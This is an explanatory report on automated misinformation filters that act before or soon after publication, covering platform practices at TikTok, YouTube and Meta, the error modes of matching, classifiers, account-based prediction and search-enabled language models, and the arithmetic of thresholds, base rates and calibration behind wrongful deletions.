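# Automated misinformation filters that act before publication: wrongful deletion, notices to users and appeals

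## What these filters are and where they are used

Many of the rules that social media platforms set for posts are enforced by software, including rules against misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not the person posting it intends to deceive. A misinformation filter is software that estimates how likely a post is to break such a rule and then triggers an action, such as deleting the post or showing it to fewer people. A pre-publication filter can block, hold or restrict a post before anyone but its author sees it. In early removal, the software deletes a post soon after it goes up, before it has spread widely. Authors may find it hard to tell which of the two has happened to them.

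Automated filters are older than the concern with misinformation. A 2026 post by EFF, a digital rights organisation, traces their history from spam filters and keyword blacklists to hash matching. A hash is a string of characters that software computes from an image or video so that it can recognise a copy later without storing the original. According to *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025), YouTube announced Content ID, which looks for copyrighted material, in 2007; Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, for images of child sexual abuse, in 2009; and several large companies announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist content in 2016.

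All of these tools look for copies of material someone has already identified. In 2017 Google said it would also use classifiers against extremist videos. A classifier is a model that learns from examples to sort posts into categories, so it can flag a new post but can also misjudge it. In 2020 the pandemic left platforms with fewer human moderators just as misinformation surged, and they relied more on automation. EFF argued at the time that this should be temporary. It now calls automated moderation "a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech online".

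### From "publish" to public

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) contains one of the more detailed public accounts of what happens to a single post, such as a short video about polling hours, after someone presses "publish". The company filed the report with California's attorney general.

TikTok screens videos before others can see them. It first checks for known material by comparing uploads with lists of hashes of child sexual abuse images and blocking any match at upload. It also runs similarity detection, which catches near-copies of videos that broke other rules. A newly filmed clip about polling hours should match nothing, so models assess it by examining its images, audio, title, description and keywords. If the models find no likely violation, the video goes public. If they find one with high confidence, the software removes the video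 without human involvement.

A hold for review falls between those two outcomes. The software passes the video to a moderator, and TikTok posts it if the moderator finds no violation. Suspected misinformation goes to a specialist moderator with access to a database of claims that fact-checkers have already examined. TikTok can also use language models to extract the factual claims from a video so that the moderator can assess each one separately.

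Platforms continue to check posts after publication. They can still remove a post early or reduce its reach. TikTok, for example, can leave a video up but bar it from the For You feed (its stream of recommended videos) or make it harder to find in search. Platforms often limit reach when nobody yet knows whether a claim is true. Under *Integrity and Authenticity*, a 2024 version of its rules, TikTok kept possible high-harm misinformation out of the feed while fact-checkers reviewed it, and did the same with unverified information about an emergency still unfolding. An accurate eyewitness report of a flood could easily count as unverified for its first few hours.

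A video can also be removed months after posting, if users report it or it gets so many views that the software sends it to moderators for another look. When TikTok learns of a new false claim, it also searches for similar content already on the platform, according to its *Combating harmful misinformation*.

### Errors that no reader can see

TikTok reports that over 96% of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 had no views when it was removed. The figure covers all of TikTok's rules together. The company presents it as a measure of protection, which it is, but it also means that for nearly all of those removals, nobody outside the company except the author could have noticed a mistake.

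When a platform removes a published post, readers have already seen it. Some may have saved it or know the subject well enough to say it was accurate, and a journalist can ask the platform why it vanished. None of this can happen when a filter blocks a post before anyone sees it. Even the author may not notice if the only sign is that a video gets no views.

A platform can more easily discover that its filter wrongly let a post through than that it wrongly blocked one, because readers can report a published post. It learns of a wrongful block only if the author complains or staff check a sample of removals. A company that judged its filter by the complaints it received would therefore tend to undercount wrongful blocks. Nobody can observe afterwards how far a blocked post would have spread or whom it would have helped.

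### Counting right and wrong decisions

A classifier gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule or be false. The system acts on posts that score above a threshold. One system may have several thresholds. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that sent a post to a human reviewer at a lower score and removed it automatically only at a very high one.

There are four possible results, depending on whether the system acted and whether the post broke the rule. This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 posts, of which 100 broke the rule.

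| | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| **Broke the rule** | 60 correct removals | 40 missed violations |
| **Did not break the rule** | 20 wrongful removals | 880 posts correctly left alone |

A wrongful removal, or false positive, is the removal of a post that did not break the rule applied to it. A missed violation, or false negative, is a post that broke the rule and stayed up. Three measures follow from the table:

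- Precision is the share of removed posts that did break the rule. Here it is 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught: 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system removed, which is 20 out of 900, or about 2%.

The owner of this filter could truthfully report that it removes only about 2% of acceptable posts, even though one in four of its removals is wrong. The owner could also advertise 94% accuracy, since the filter got 940 of the 1,000 posts right. Kayyali warns that a platform can tell a lawmaker that a classifier is "99% accurate" and mean any one of these measures.

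### How common the practice is

Strict blocking before publication is best established for known material, where the software only has to recognise a copy. It is less common for misinformation. One reason, according to *Content Moderation*, a guide that the Mozilla Foundation wrote with four other advocacy groups in about 2021, is that blocking in advance works best when the forbidden category is clearly defined. Software is often poor at judging context, so wrongful removal is more likely when the definition is fluid, and the definition of "misleading" is very fluid.

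TikTok's own description partly fits this. The company says it reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity, and that misinformation needs additional context from its specialists. Still, automatic removal for misinformation does occur. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on the duties of online platforms, requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content, and an EU database collects these statements. One entry, TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026), concerns a video posted on 18 May 2026. TikTok removed it the same day across 29 European countries for misinformation and marked the decision as "fully automated". The entry doesn't include the hour of posting or a view count, so TikTok may have blocked the video before publication or removed it soon afterwards. This single case is also very little evidence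 of how often such automatic removals happen.

TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results*. Automated systems detected and removed about 153 million of them, or 87%. These figures cover removals under all of TikTok's rules, including those on misinformation. The removed videos made up roughly 0.5% of uploads, which implies about 35 billion uploads in three months. No workforce could review that many videos before publication, which is the main practical argument for having software check them first.

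YouTube has put more of its effort into limiting how far misinformation spreads. Its February 2022 blog post, *Inside Responsibility*, set the goal of "catching new misinformation before it goes viral", which mostly means acting on videos after they are published. The company was responding to embarrassment as much as principle. Platformer's *YouTube's Neal Mohan on the next phase of the misinformation fight* gives the example of "Plandemic", a conspiracy video that reached 8 million views in May 2020 before YouTube took it down. A month before the blog post, 80 fact-checking groups had told YouTube that it was doing too little, according to SiliconANGLE's *YouTube looking for new ways to fight the spread of misinformation* (2022).

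Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, explained that a model could learn from a large archive of videos about old conspiracy theories, such as those about the moon landing, but would have few examples of a new claim. YouTube planned to retrain its models continuously and to add keywords in more languages and information from regional analysts. But it would usually just recommend borderline videos, which come close to breaking a rule without doing so, less often. YouTube had also considered disabling the share button on these videos, but Mohan was unsure about this step, and the company worried that it might restrict viewers' freedom too much.

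YouTube removed content when it had a specific rule to apply. After people in Britain burned down mobile phone masts because of a theory that 5G spread the coronavirus, YouTube changed its guidelines to forbid the theory. Mohan wrote that it could do so quickly because health authorities had already issued guidance that it could base a policy on.

### What the platforms still remove

In 2026 the large platforms' removal rules are much narrower than the word "misinformation" suggests. Meta acknowledges at the start of its published policy, *Misinformation* (as of August 2026), that nobody could write a complete list of forbidden falsehoods. Meta removes three kinds of misinformation. The first is false claims and rumours likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. The second is harmful health misinformation, including specific listed claims about vaccines and the promotion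 of dangerous "miracle cures" such as bleach. The third is content likely to interfere with voting or a census, such as a wrong polling date or a false claim that immigration officers are at a polling place.

Meta tries to make other misinformation less prominent or to add context to it. It uses fact-checking organisations for this outside the United States, and inside the country it uses Community Notes, which lets users attach explanations to posts. Advertisements are a partial exception, because Meta may reject an ad that contains realistic but digitally altered media with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

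The distinctions within these categories can be subtle. Meta's policy requires the removal of posts denying that the polio vaccine prevents polio, but allows posts denying that the COVID-19 vaccine prevents COVID-19. A filter trained to detect vaccine scepticism in general would wrongly flag the COVID-19 posts.

Under Meta's definitions, removing a true post is also not necessarily wrongful. Meta defines misinformation as a claim that an authoritative third party has determined to be false. It also removes "unverifiable rumours", whose source its expert partners find extremely hard or impossible to trace, if those partners think that violence is likely to follow. Some of these rumours will turn out to be true, so a removal that is correct under the rule can still deprive the public of accurate information.

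As of April 2026, YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* forbids content that contradicts local health authorities' guidance on specified conditions and substances and poses a serious risk of egregious harm. YouTube acknowledges there that its policies may lag behind new guidance. It has retired its last stand-alone COVID-19 rules but still removes false claims about vaccines, cancer treatments and other subjects, with possible exceptions for satire, scientific discussion and first-hand experience. YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* provide for removing false voting information and false claims that a candidate is ineligible, and they refer to separate rules on doctored footage and on old footage passed off as new.

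In explaining the May removal, TikTok said it forbids misinformation that could cause significant harm to individuals or society. Its latest guidelines, which took effect on 24 September 2026, still include misinformation and election interference as grounds for removal, according to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses platforms' terms.

### Meta's shift to language models in 2026

The rules have stayed fairly stable this year, but the reviewers are changing. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to interpret and generate language. Meta's examples of violations the tools would target were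 scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but not misinformation. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised a phased rollout in which a model would take the lead only after it had consistently outperformed the existing systems in all tests.

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some categories of violation by the end of 2026. Wallace (2026) cites both figures from the *Financial Times* in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. They cover Meta's moderation in general. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds, from the same reporting, that the models were trained partly on human reviewers' past appeal decisions, and that Meta told staff to switch from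 Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Informants said the motive was cost. Meta denies this and points to internal tests in which the models made fewer errors than people.

The shift matters most when a post is held for review. Previously, a post could go to a person when the classifier's result was uncertain. If the requests that Meta has automated include those cases, a second model now often decides them. Some employees think the company has moved too fast. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in late November staff told the *Guardian* that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size and that the systems often took down posts they should have left alone. Meta disputes this and says that users can still appeal. It has said that people will continue to make its highest-risk decisions, and its examples include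 appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, but not appeals over a single deleted post.

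## How software predicts that a post is false, and why it errs

Software that screens a post cannot observe the event the post describes, so it predicts whether the post is false from its words, images and sound, records of the account behind it, and what other people have already written on the subject. The four main methods are matching the post with claims that fact-checkers have examined, scoring it with a classifier, looking at who is posting and what their communities discuss, and having a language model search for evidence. Platforms can combine these methods.

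### Matching a post with claims already checked

Matching relies on a database of fact-checked claims and their verdicts. The software transcribes any speech in the post and picks out the factual claims. It converts each claim into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and compares it with the embeddings in the database. If the similarity passes a set threshold, the software outputs the matching claim and its verdict.

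Comparing embeddings catches paraphrases, which hash matching cannot do, but similar embeddings mostly indicate a similar subject. Gerard, Blas and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction*, used embeddings to sort social media posts into groups about the same issue or event. They set the similarity threshold at 0.90, where 1 means identical, and two annotators who checked a sample found the grouping right 91.5% of the time. Even accurate grouping of this kind does not separate a post that spreads a rumour from one that refutes it, because both are about the same issue. Matching typically errs by attaching an old verdict to a post that asserts something else, either because the post denies the claim or because it changes the one detail, such as a date or a closing time, that made the original false.

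Matching also depends on somebody having checked the claim, and most posts have no entry to match. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) points out that fact-checking organisations concentrate on posts that have spread widely or seem likely to have a large impact.

Still, old claims often come back. For *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 English-language claims that circulated in the last three months of 2025. Depending on the language model they tested, between 17% and 29% of these claims rested largely on facts the model appeared to have stored already. One claim, that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, was true of Scarborough in 2022. In an interview for *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the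 Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), the marketing researcher Cameron Martel said AI is very helpful for "well debunked conspiracy theories or often repeated myths".

### Classifiers

In the simplest classifiers, every word has a weight. The software multiplies each weight by a measure of how prominent the word is in the post, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. During training, it adjusts the weights until the scores fit examples that people have labelled as false or reliable. Neural networks use patterns of words in context, or patterns in an image, instead of word counts. Like the simplest classifiers, they learn from labelled examples and score a post without looking anything up.

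Training rewards a classifier for using any difference between the examples labelled true and those labelled false, whether or not the difference has to do with truth. The two sets often differ a great deal, because checking articles one by one is expensive and many datasets give every article its publisher's label. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova warn in *Yesterday's News* (2024) that a classifier can then succeed by recognising a few publishers' habits without assessing any claim.

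Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that a classifier had learned to recognise a news agency's house style. It was trained on a popular dataset on which researchers routinely report scores above 98%. The dataset's 21,417 "real" articles all come from Reuters, and its 23,481 "fake" ones come from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Among the strongest signs of a real article were the word "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in agency reporting. Signs of a fake one included "video" and "featured image". The classifier still did nearly as well after Verma deleted the 1,000 most telling words.

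The standard test, a random split, hides this weakness. Researchers shuffle the dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest, so the same publishers and stories appear in both parts. Verma compared the random split with tests on later articles, on topics absent from the training data, and on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements rated by PolitiFact's fact-checkers. The table shows the false positive rate in each test, calculated from Verma's results, for a simple word-weighting model and for DistilBERT, a small neural language model.

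| Test | Word-weighting model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Later dates | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Unseen topics | 5.5% | 77% |
| Different dataset (LIAR) | 62% | 54% |

DistilBERT was clearly the better model on the random split, but it flagged about three-quarters of genuine articles as fake when they were about world news instead of American politics. Its owner would have had no warning of this during development, because it scored almost perfectly on the validation data.

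DistilBERT still gave most fake articles higher scores than most genuine ones. A threshold better suited to the new material would have prevented many of its errors, but finding one takes labelled examples of the new topic, and a platform has none when a story breaks. The LIAR result also needs some caution, because Verma changed the length of the text as well as its source. LIAR's statements average 18 words, against more than 400 for the news articles. Even so, both models ranked LIAR's true and false statements barely better than chance.

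Later dates alone made almost no difference here, because the publishers kept their styles from one year to the next. *It's about Time* (2023), however, compared random splits with chronological ones on several collections of social media rumours and found that random splits overstated the performance of every model tested, most of all on collections of only a few hundred posts. The two results may differ because time matters when it brings new events and new sources. Consistent with this, Verhoeven and colleagues found that unfamiliar kinds of publisher reduced their model's performance more than the passing of years did. A filter has to handle both new events and unfamiliar accounts when a story breaks.

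*Truth over Tricks* (2025) reports that detectors that did well on a standard dataset did up to 39.8% worse on items that required factual knowledge. Classifiers, then, typically err by treating an unfamiliar style or subject as a sign that a post is false, and many honest amateurs write in unfamiliar styles.

### Predictions from accounts and communities

Some researchers study the account instead of the post. In *Identifying Twitter users who repost unreliable news sources with linguistic information*, Mu and Aletras (2020) of the University of Sheffield tried to predict whether users would later share unreliable sources, based on everyday tweets from before those users had shared any news.

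The researchers started from a list of news accounts that others had classified as reliable (251) or unreliable (159), and found 6,266 users who had retweeted them. They counted a user as unreliable after at least three retweets of unreliable sources, even if the user also shared reliable ones. The models received only the user's own tweets from before the first news retweet. The best model reached a macro F1 of 79.7 out of 100, compared with about 50 for flipping a coin. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the groups so that a small group counts as much as a large one.

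Ordinary tweets give some indication of whether a user will later share unreliable sources. Users who went on to do so wrote more about "war", "government" and "truth", while the others wrote more about "school" and "mom". Each of these correlations was weak, and the model misclassified roughly one user in five. It was especially likely to misclassify reliable users who had written only a few dozen tweets.

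Even a perfect version of this model would not show whether a given post is false. Mu and Aletras labelled news sources as a whole, and an unreliable source can publish an accurate story. Foreign correspondents also tweet about war and government, so a filter that used such a score could treat their true posts as riskier because of how they usually write.

de Alfaro, Di Pierro and colleagues (2018), in *Reputation Systems for News on Twitter*, had earlier combined the identities of the accounts sharing an article with the words of its title and description. They reported a false positive rate below 1% for mainstream websites, which is reassuring for large newspapers but leaves open how small or new sites would fare. They also had a milder use in mind than blocking, namely telling readers which news sites deserve scepticism. The line of research continues: *SMSD* (2026) tests predictions about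 accounts in chronological order, on users who join a conversation after the model's training period.

The work by Gerard and colleagues, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, concerns communities instead of individuals. Suppose a story is circulating on Telegram. Their system estimates whether it will reach X, and it does so in several steps:

1. A language model reduces each post to its core claim, removing the slang and formatting of the platform.
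2. The software groups similar claims into narratives.
3. It links users who tend to discuss the same narratives, even if they use different platforms and have never been in contact.
4. For users on X, it counts how many of their "neighbours" on Telegram have taken up the story in the past week.
5. A classifier turns these counts into a forecast of whether the story will appear in at least ten posts on X within 3, 7 or 14 days.

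The researchers tested this on 5.7 million posts by nearly a million users of X, TikTok, Truth Social and Telegram, from April to November 2024. The system reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 when it also used data on how often stories had moved between each pair of platforms. AUC is the probability that the system scores a story that spread higher than one that did not, so random guessing would give 0.5. The best competing network method reached 0.69 to 0.79. When the researchers replayed the data in order, the system detected the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, on Telegram on 2 September 2024 and correctly predicted that it would reach X within three days.

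The university's own news article, Ballon's *What If We Could See Disinformation Coming?*, mistakenly describes this AUC as "over 94% accuracy". The forecasts' precision was between 63% and 74%, so roughly a third of the stories that the system predicted would spread did not. The forecasts are still useful to fact-checkers deciding what to look at first, and precision rose to 80% among the top 1% of predictions.

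This forecast would be a poor reason to delete anything. The researchers state that their system does not judge content, and a true story moving between the same communities would get the same forecast. Methods based on accounts and communities err by treating a post as suspect because of a person's habits, or the habits of people with similar interests, when the post itself may be accurate.

### Language models that look for evidence

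A language model with a search tool comes closer to fact-checking. DEFAME, the system that He and colleagues used, takes a claim and any image attached to it. The model writes a search query, reads the three most relevant web pages and decides whether to search again. It then gives a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough evidence) and an explanation. Unlike the other methods, this one can discover that a surprising claim is true.

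Software can label posts on familiar topics accurately. *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (2025) compared a language model's labels for Reddit posts with those of human annotators. The labels differed on 6 of 100 posts in one collection and 3 of 100 in another. In the second collection, the model flagged two posts that the annotators had considered fine and missed one that they had flagged. Two human annotators might well disagree that often.

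Language models can also use reasoning to judge claims when no database contains a verdict. In November 2025, for example, a claim spread that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Senators must be at least 30, and he was born in 2006. A model can combine those two facts from memory and flag the claim as doubtful without any new reporting.

He and colleagues tested six models on the 154 of their 901 claims that none of the models appeared able to check from stored knowledge, and let each model search the web. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%, and macro F1 stayed below 56. A program that always answered "refuted" would have been right on 68% of these claims, because fact-checkers mostly pick false claims to write about. Gemini 3.0 Pro was right on 71% of claims that largely matched its stored knowledge and 61% of the rest. It also changed the direction of its searches more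 often when a claim was new to it.

These claims are hard to judge, since professionals had thought them worth investigating, and newer models would very likely do better. Only 19 of the 154 claims were true, too few to show how often such a system would reject an accurate post. It is easier to document how often systems accept misleading posts. In a study Glauser cites, the chatbots Perplexity and Grok rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that X's Community Notes had labelled misleading.

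A model can err when what it learned in training conflicts with what its search returns. It may keep an outdated fact when the evidence has changed, or give up a correct one because of a bad web page. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) presents a test of this conflict that uses 10,866 claims. The software can also judge the same claim differently when it is reworded. Yajima and colleagues describe how someone could reword a false claim until the software labels it true. An honest author's post might also fail only because of how it is worded.

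The most important error for a pre-publication filter is probably a confident verdict based on little evidence. In an example Glauser takes from Al Jazeera, Grok wrongly named a transgender pilot as responsible for a helicopter crash while the story was still breaking.

### What is missing at the moment of posting

All four methods improve as a story ages, because fact-checkers publish verdicts, readers reply with corrections, reporters investigate, and a pattern of sharing emerges. A filter that acts before publication has no replies or shares to analyze. Often there is no fact-check either, and sometimes nobody yet knows whether the claim is true.

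In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance. They took 737 news events from November 2025 and used a language model to write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. About a third of the claims were true, a third false and a third impossible to settle. For each claim, the models under test received only the evidence available three days before the event made headlines, on that day, or three days after. Human reviewers decided what a careful person could have concluded from the evidence at each point.

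| Evidence available | Could be judged true | Could be judged false | Could not be settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| Headline day | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

Almost all the change came between the first date and the second. By the day of the headline, a language model with a search tool can find press coverage of the story. Someone at the scene may post hours before that coverage appears.

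Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the best model overall, identified the final truth 52% of the time on the earliest evidence, 80% on the headline day and 82% three days later. The 82% is a good result because the model had to choose among three answers and could not have memorised such recent events. A smaller model from the same family came within three points of Qwen3-235B's average score at about a fourteenth of the cost of GPT-5.2, which matters to a platform with billions of uploads.

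Xu and colleagues also ran a version in which "ambiguous" was the right answer whenever the evidence was insufficient. On the earliest evidence, GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 24%. Since 84% of the claims could not be settled at that point, Llama must have given a definite verdict on at least seven in ten of those. In a filter, each "false" among those verdicts could block a post that later proves accurate.

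### Two accurate posts

Two invented posts, both accurate, show how these errors arise. In the first, an election volunteer writes, "People are sharing a message that polls close at 5 p.m. today. That's wrong. Polls close at 8."

Matching is likely to go wrong here. The software extracts the claim that polls close at 5, finds it in the database and returns the verdict "false", which is correct for the rumour but not for the post denying it. The software can avoid this error only if it also checks whether the author endorses or denies the claim. A classifier trained on voting rumours finds nearly all of their vocabulary in the post, and whether "that's wrong" outweighs the other words depends on how many corrections its training data contained. The volunteer's history may not help either. Someone who rebuts rumours every day discusses the same narratives as the people who spread them, so a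 network that links users by subject, as the USC system does, could place them close together.

A language model has the best chance because it can read the whole post and look up the hours on the county's website. It loses that advantage if an earlier stage passes it only the sentence about 5 p.m. Automated moderation has removed posts by real fact-checkers.

The second post is a shaky video that a resident uploads at 6 a.m. with the caption "water coming over the levee at mill road get out now". The county confirms the breach at 9.

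At 6 there is nothing to match the post against, except perhaps a false rumour about the same levee from last spring. A classifier that associates reliability with attribution and tidy datelines finds neither. If the resident has posted only a dozen times before, a model like the Sheffield one has little evidence to use and may well classify a reliable person as unreliable. The language model searches and finds yesterday's statement from the county that all levees are holding. Because that statement is a day old, the right answer is "not enough evidence" rather than "refuted", but the video still goes unpublished if the platform holds whatever it cannot verify. At 9.05 the same software would find the county's announcement and let the video through, three hours after the warning was needed.

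### Satire, changing facts and smaller languages

Satire is deliberately false, and researchers disagree on whether to count it as misinformation. Verhoeven and colleagues found that some datasets explicitly include it and others explicitly exclude it. A classifier trained on the first kind will flag satirical articles because it learned from satire labelled as misinformation. One trained on the second kind has had no examples of satire to learn from and may treat it as ordinary falsehood. Mu and Aletras dropped sites such as *The Onion* from their list because these don't aim to deceive. That suited their purpose, but their results don't cover people who share jokes. A language model can recognise a well-known satirical site by name, but it has less information to use when the comedian is unknown or a screenshot has lost its source.

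Some claims are true on one date and false on another. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) gives the example of a claim that Alice is a company's chief executive, which can only be judged for a particular time, and its benchmark attaches a reference date to such claims. A moderation database needs the same information, or it will keep returning an outdated verdict after Alice has resigned. Health advice and emergency instructions pose the same problem, with more at stake. The benchmark also excludes two fact-checking sites from the evidence so that models cannot look up the published answer, which brings the test closer to a filter's task when a claim is new.

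Language is the least well-measured source of error. The tests by Xu and colleagues, He and colleagues, Verma, and Mu and Aletras all used English. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which detectors did worse on languages or cultures absent from their training data. This is to be expected, because a language with few speakers online has fewer labelled examples for training a classifier, fewer fact-checks to match and fewer web pages to retrieve. Speech recognition, which runs before any of these methods, also tends to make more mistakes in such a language.

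Some recent work goes beyond English. The benchmark with the reference dates draws on questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media, and *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) trains Portuguese-language models on claims by Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro and tests them month by month on his later claims. But Japanese and Portuguese have a great deal of written text, so these studies cannot show how much worse a filter would do in languages with far less, such as Tigrinya or Quechua.

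Models can lack local knowledge even in English. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 on fake news about different subjects. Both did best on AI and technology and significantly worse on COVID-19 and public health, and GPT-5.1 was also comparatively weak on local and community news. The paper suggests that training data contains plenty about technology but much less of the regional context that a local story needs. A flood warning in a minority language would combine several of these disadvantages.

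## Choosing the threshold and the action

A score has no effect on a post until people at the platform choose the threshold above which the software acts and the action it takes. They can change both without retraining the model. A lower threshold catches more misinformation but also deletes more accurate posts. How many more depends largely on the base rate, the share of all posts that are misinformation.

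### How a small error rate becomes many deletions

Suppose a platform receives one million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are false. Its filter has a recall of 90%, so it deletes 9,000 of the false posts. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also deletes 9,900 of the 990,000 accurate posts, which is more than the number of false posts it deletes.

| Base rate | False positive rate | False posts deleted | Accurate posts deleted | Precision |
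|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its previous value raises precision to 90.1%. But if only 0.1% of posts are false, the same filter's precision falls to 47.4%. On a platform with about 35 billion uploads a quarter, as TikTok's figures imply, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean roughly 35 million wrongful removals a quarter.

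The general formula, with π for the base rate, is:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates what share of alerts from detectors of AI-generated images would be correct. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct. For a system that combined several detectors, only 13% would be, because its false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

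The base rate can even change which of two models is better. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on harmful content in general, using a collection in which about half the items were harmful. Qwen2.5-32B classified 86% of items correctly and OLMo-2-7B 68%, mostly because OLMo missed more than half of the harmful ones. But OLMo wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless items, against 19% for Qwen. If no more than 5% of posts are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, OLMo is the better choice, because nearly all posts are harmless and it wrongly flags fewer of those.

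Nobody outside the platforms has a good estimate of the base rate of misinformation that a pre-publication filter faces. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, write that misinformation is typically a small fraction of all online content. Their fact-checkers labelled about 3,000 posts in each of four languages, taken from six platforms in spring 2025. LinkedIn supplied random samples, but on the other platforms the researchers mostly had to search for keywords on subjects such as migration, climate change and health. About half of the keywords were ambiguous or associated with misinformation, and widely viewed posts were more likely to be selected.

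That design suits the researchers' question of how much misinformation users are exposed to. But a filter has to screen every upload, including holiday videos and clips that almost nobody will watch, so the base rate of misinformation in what it screens is probably much lower. A platform can raise the base rate by running the filter only on posts about a subject where false claims are common, such as voting procedures in the week of an election. With the same false positive rate, a much smaller share of the filter's deletions would then be wrongful.

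### When deletion is worth the risk

The arithmetic above counts wrongful removals and missed violations but does not weight them by how much harm each does. Let p be the probability that a particular post is false, C_FP the harm from deleting an accurate post, and C_FN the harm from leaving a false one up.

Deleting the post does harm only if it is accurate, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it up does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Deletion is the cheaper choice when

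(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If deleting an accurate post is nine times as bad as leaving a false one, the platform should delete only posts that are more than 90% likely to be false. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Elkan (2001) makes the general point in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent. The same logic can justify deleting a post that is probably accurate, if a false one would do enough harm.

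In Elkan's bank example, costs can also vary by case, since approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. A platform could similarly set a lower threshold for accounts with millions of followers, whose false posts would do more damage. But deleting an accurate post by such an account also deprives more people of it. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms, so if both are ten times greater, it stays the same.

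The formula does not specify who decides how much harm each kind of error does. Most of the harm from a wrongful removal falls on the author and on people who would have read the post, but the platform chooses the threshold. A company that counted only its own losses, such as departing advertisers or fines, could choose a very different threshold. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant".

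In practice the formula is most useful for working out what a platform's existing threshold implies. A platform that deletes posts when the estimated probability of a violation reaches 70% implicitly treats a wrongful removal as only a little over twice as bad as a missed violation, and critics can ask it to defend that judgment.

### Why the score has to be calibrated

The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning, for example, that about 90% of posts scored 0.9 turn out to be false. A model can rank most false posts above most accurate ones and still give scores that are far too high.

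Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. When the model gave a 0.97 probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. Suppose, as above, that wrongly deleting a comment is a loss of 9 and leaving a toxic one up is a loss of 1. A platform that trusted the 0.97 would delete the comment and expect a loss of 0.27 (0.03 × 9). If the true probability were 0.49, the expected loss from deletion would be 4.59, over nine times that of leaving the comment up. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so the raters' average is not a probability of error in the way it would be for a claim about polling hours, but overconfidence does the same damage in both cases.

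Some recent models are much better calibrated. Yadav also tested 14 recent models on 56 comments. The average gap between stated and observed probability ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6-sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are rough because the test used so few comments.

Overconfidence is also fairly easy to reduce. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison, small open models from around 2024, were overconfident. Hu corrected each with a single number, called a temperature, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. This cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its former size, but it did not change the order of the posts, so it cannot help a model that ranks accurate posts above false ones.

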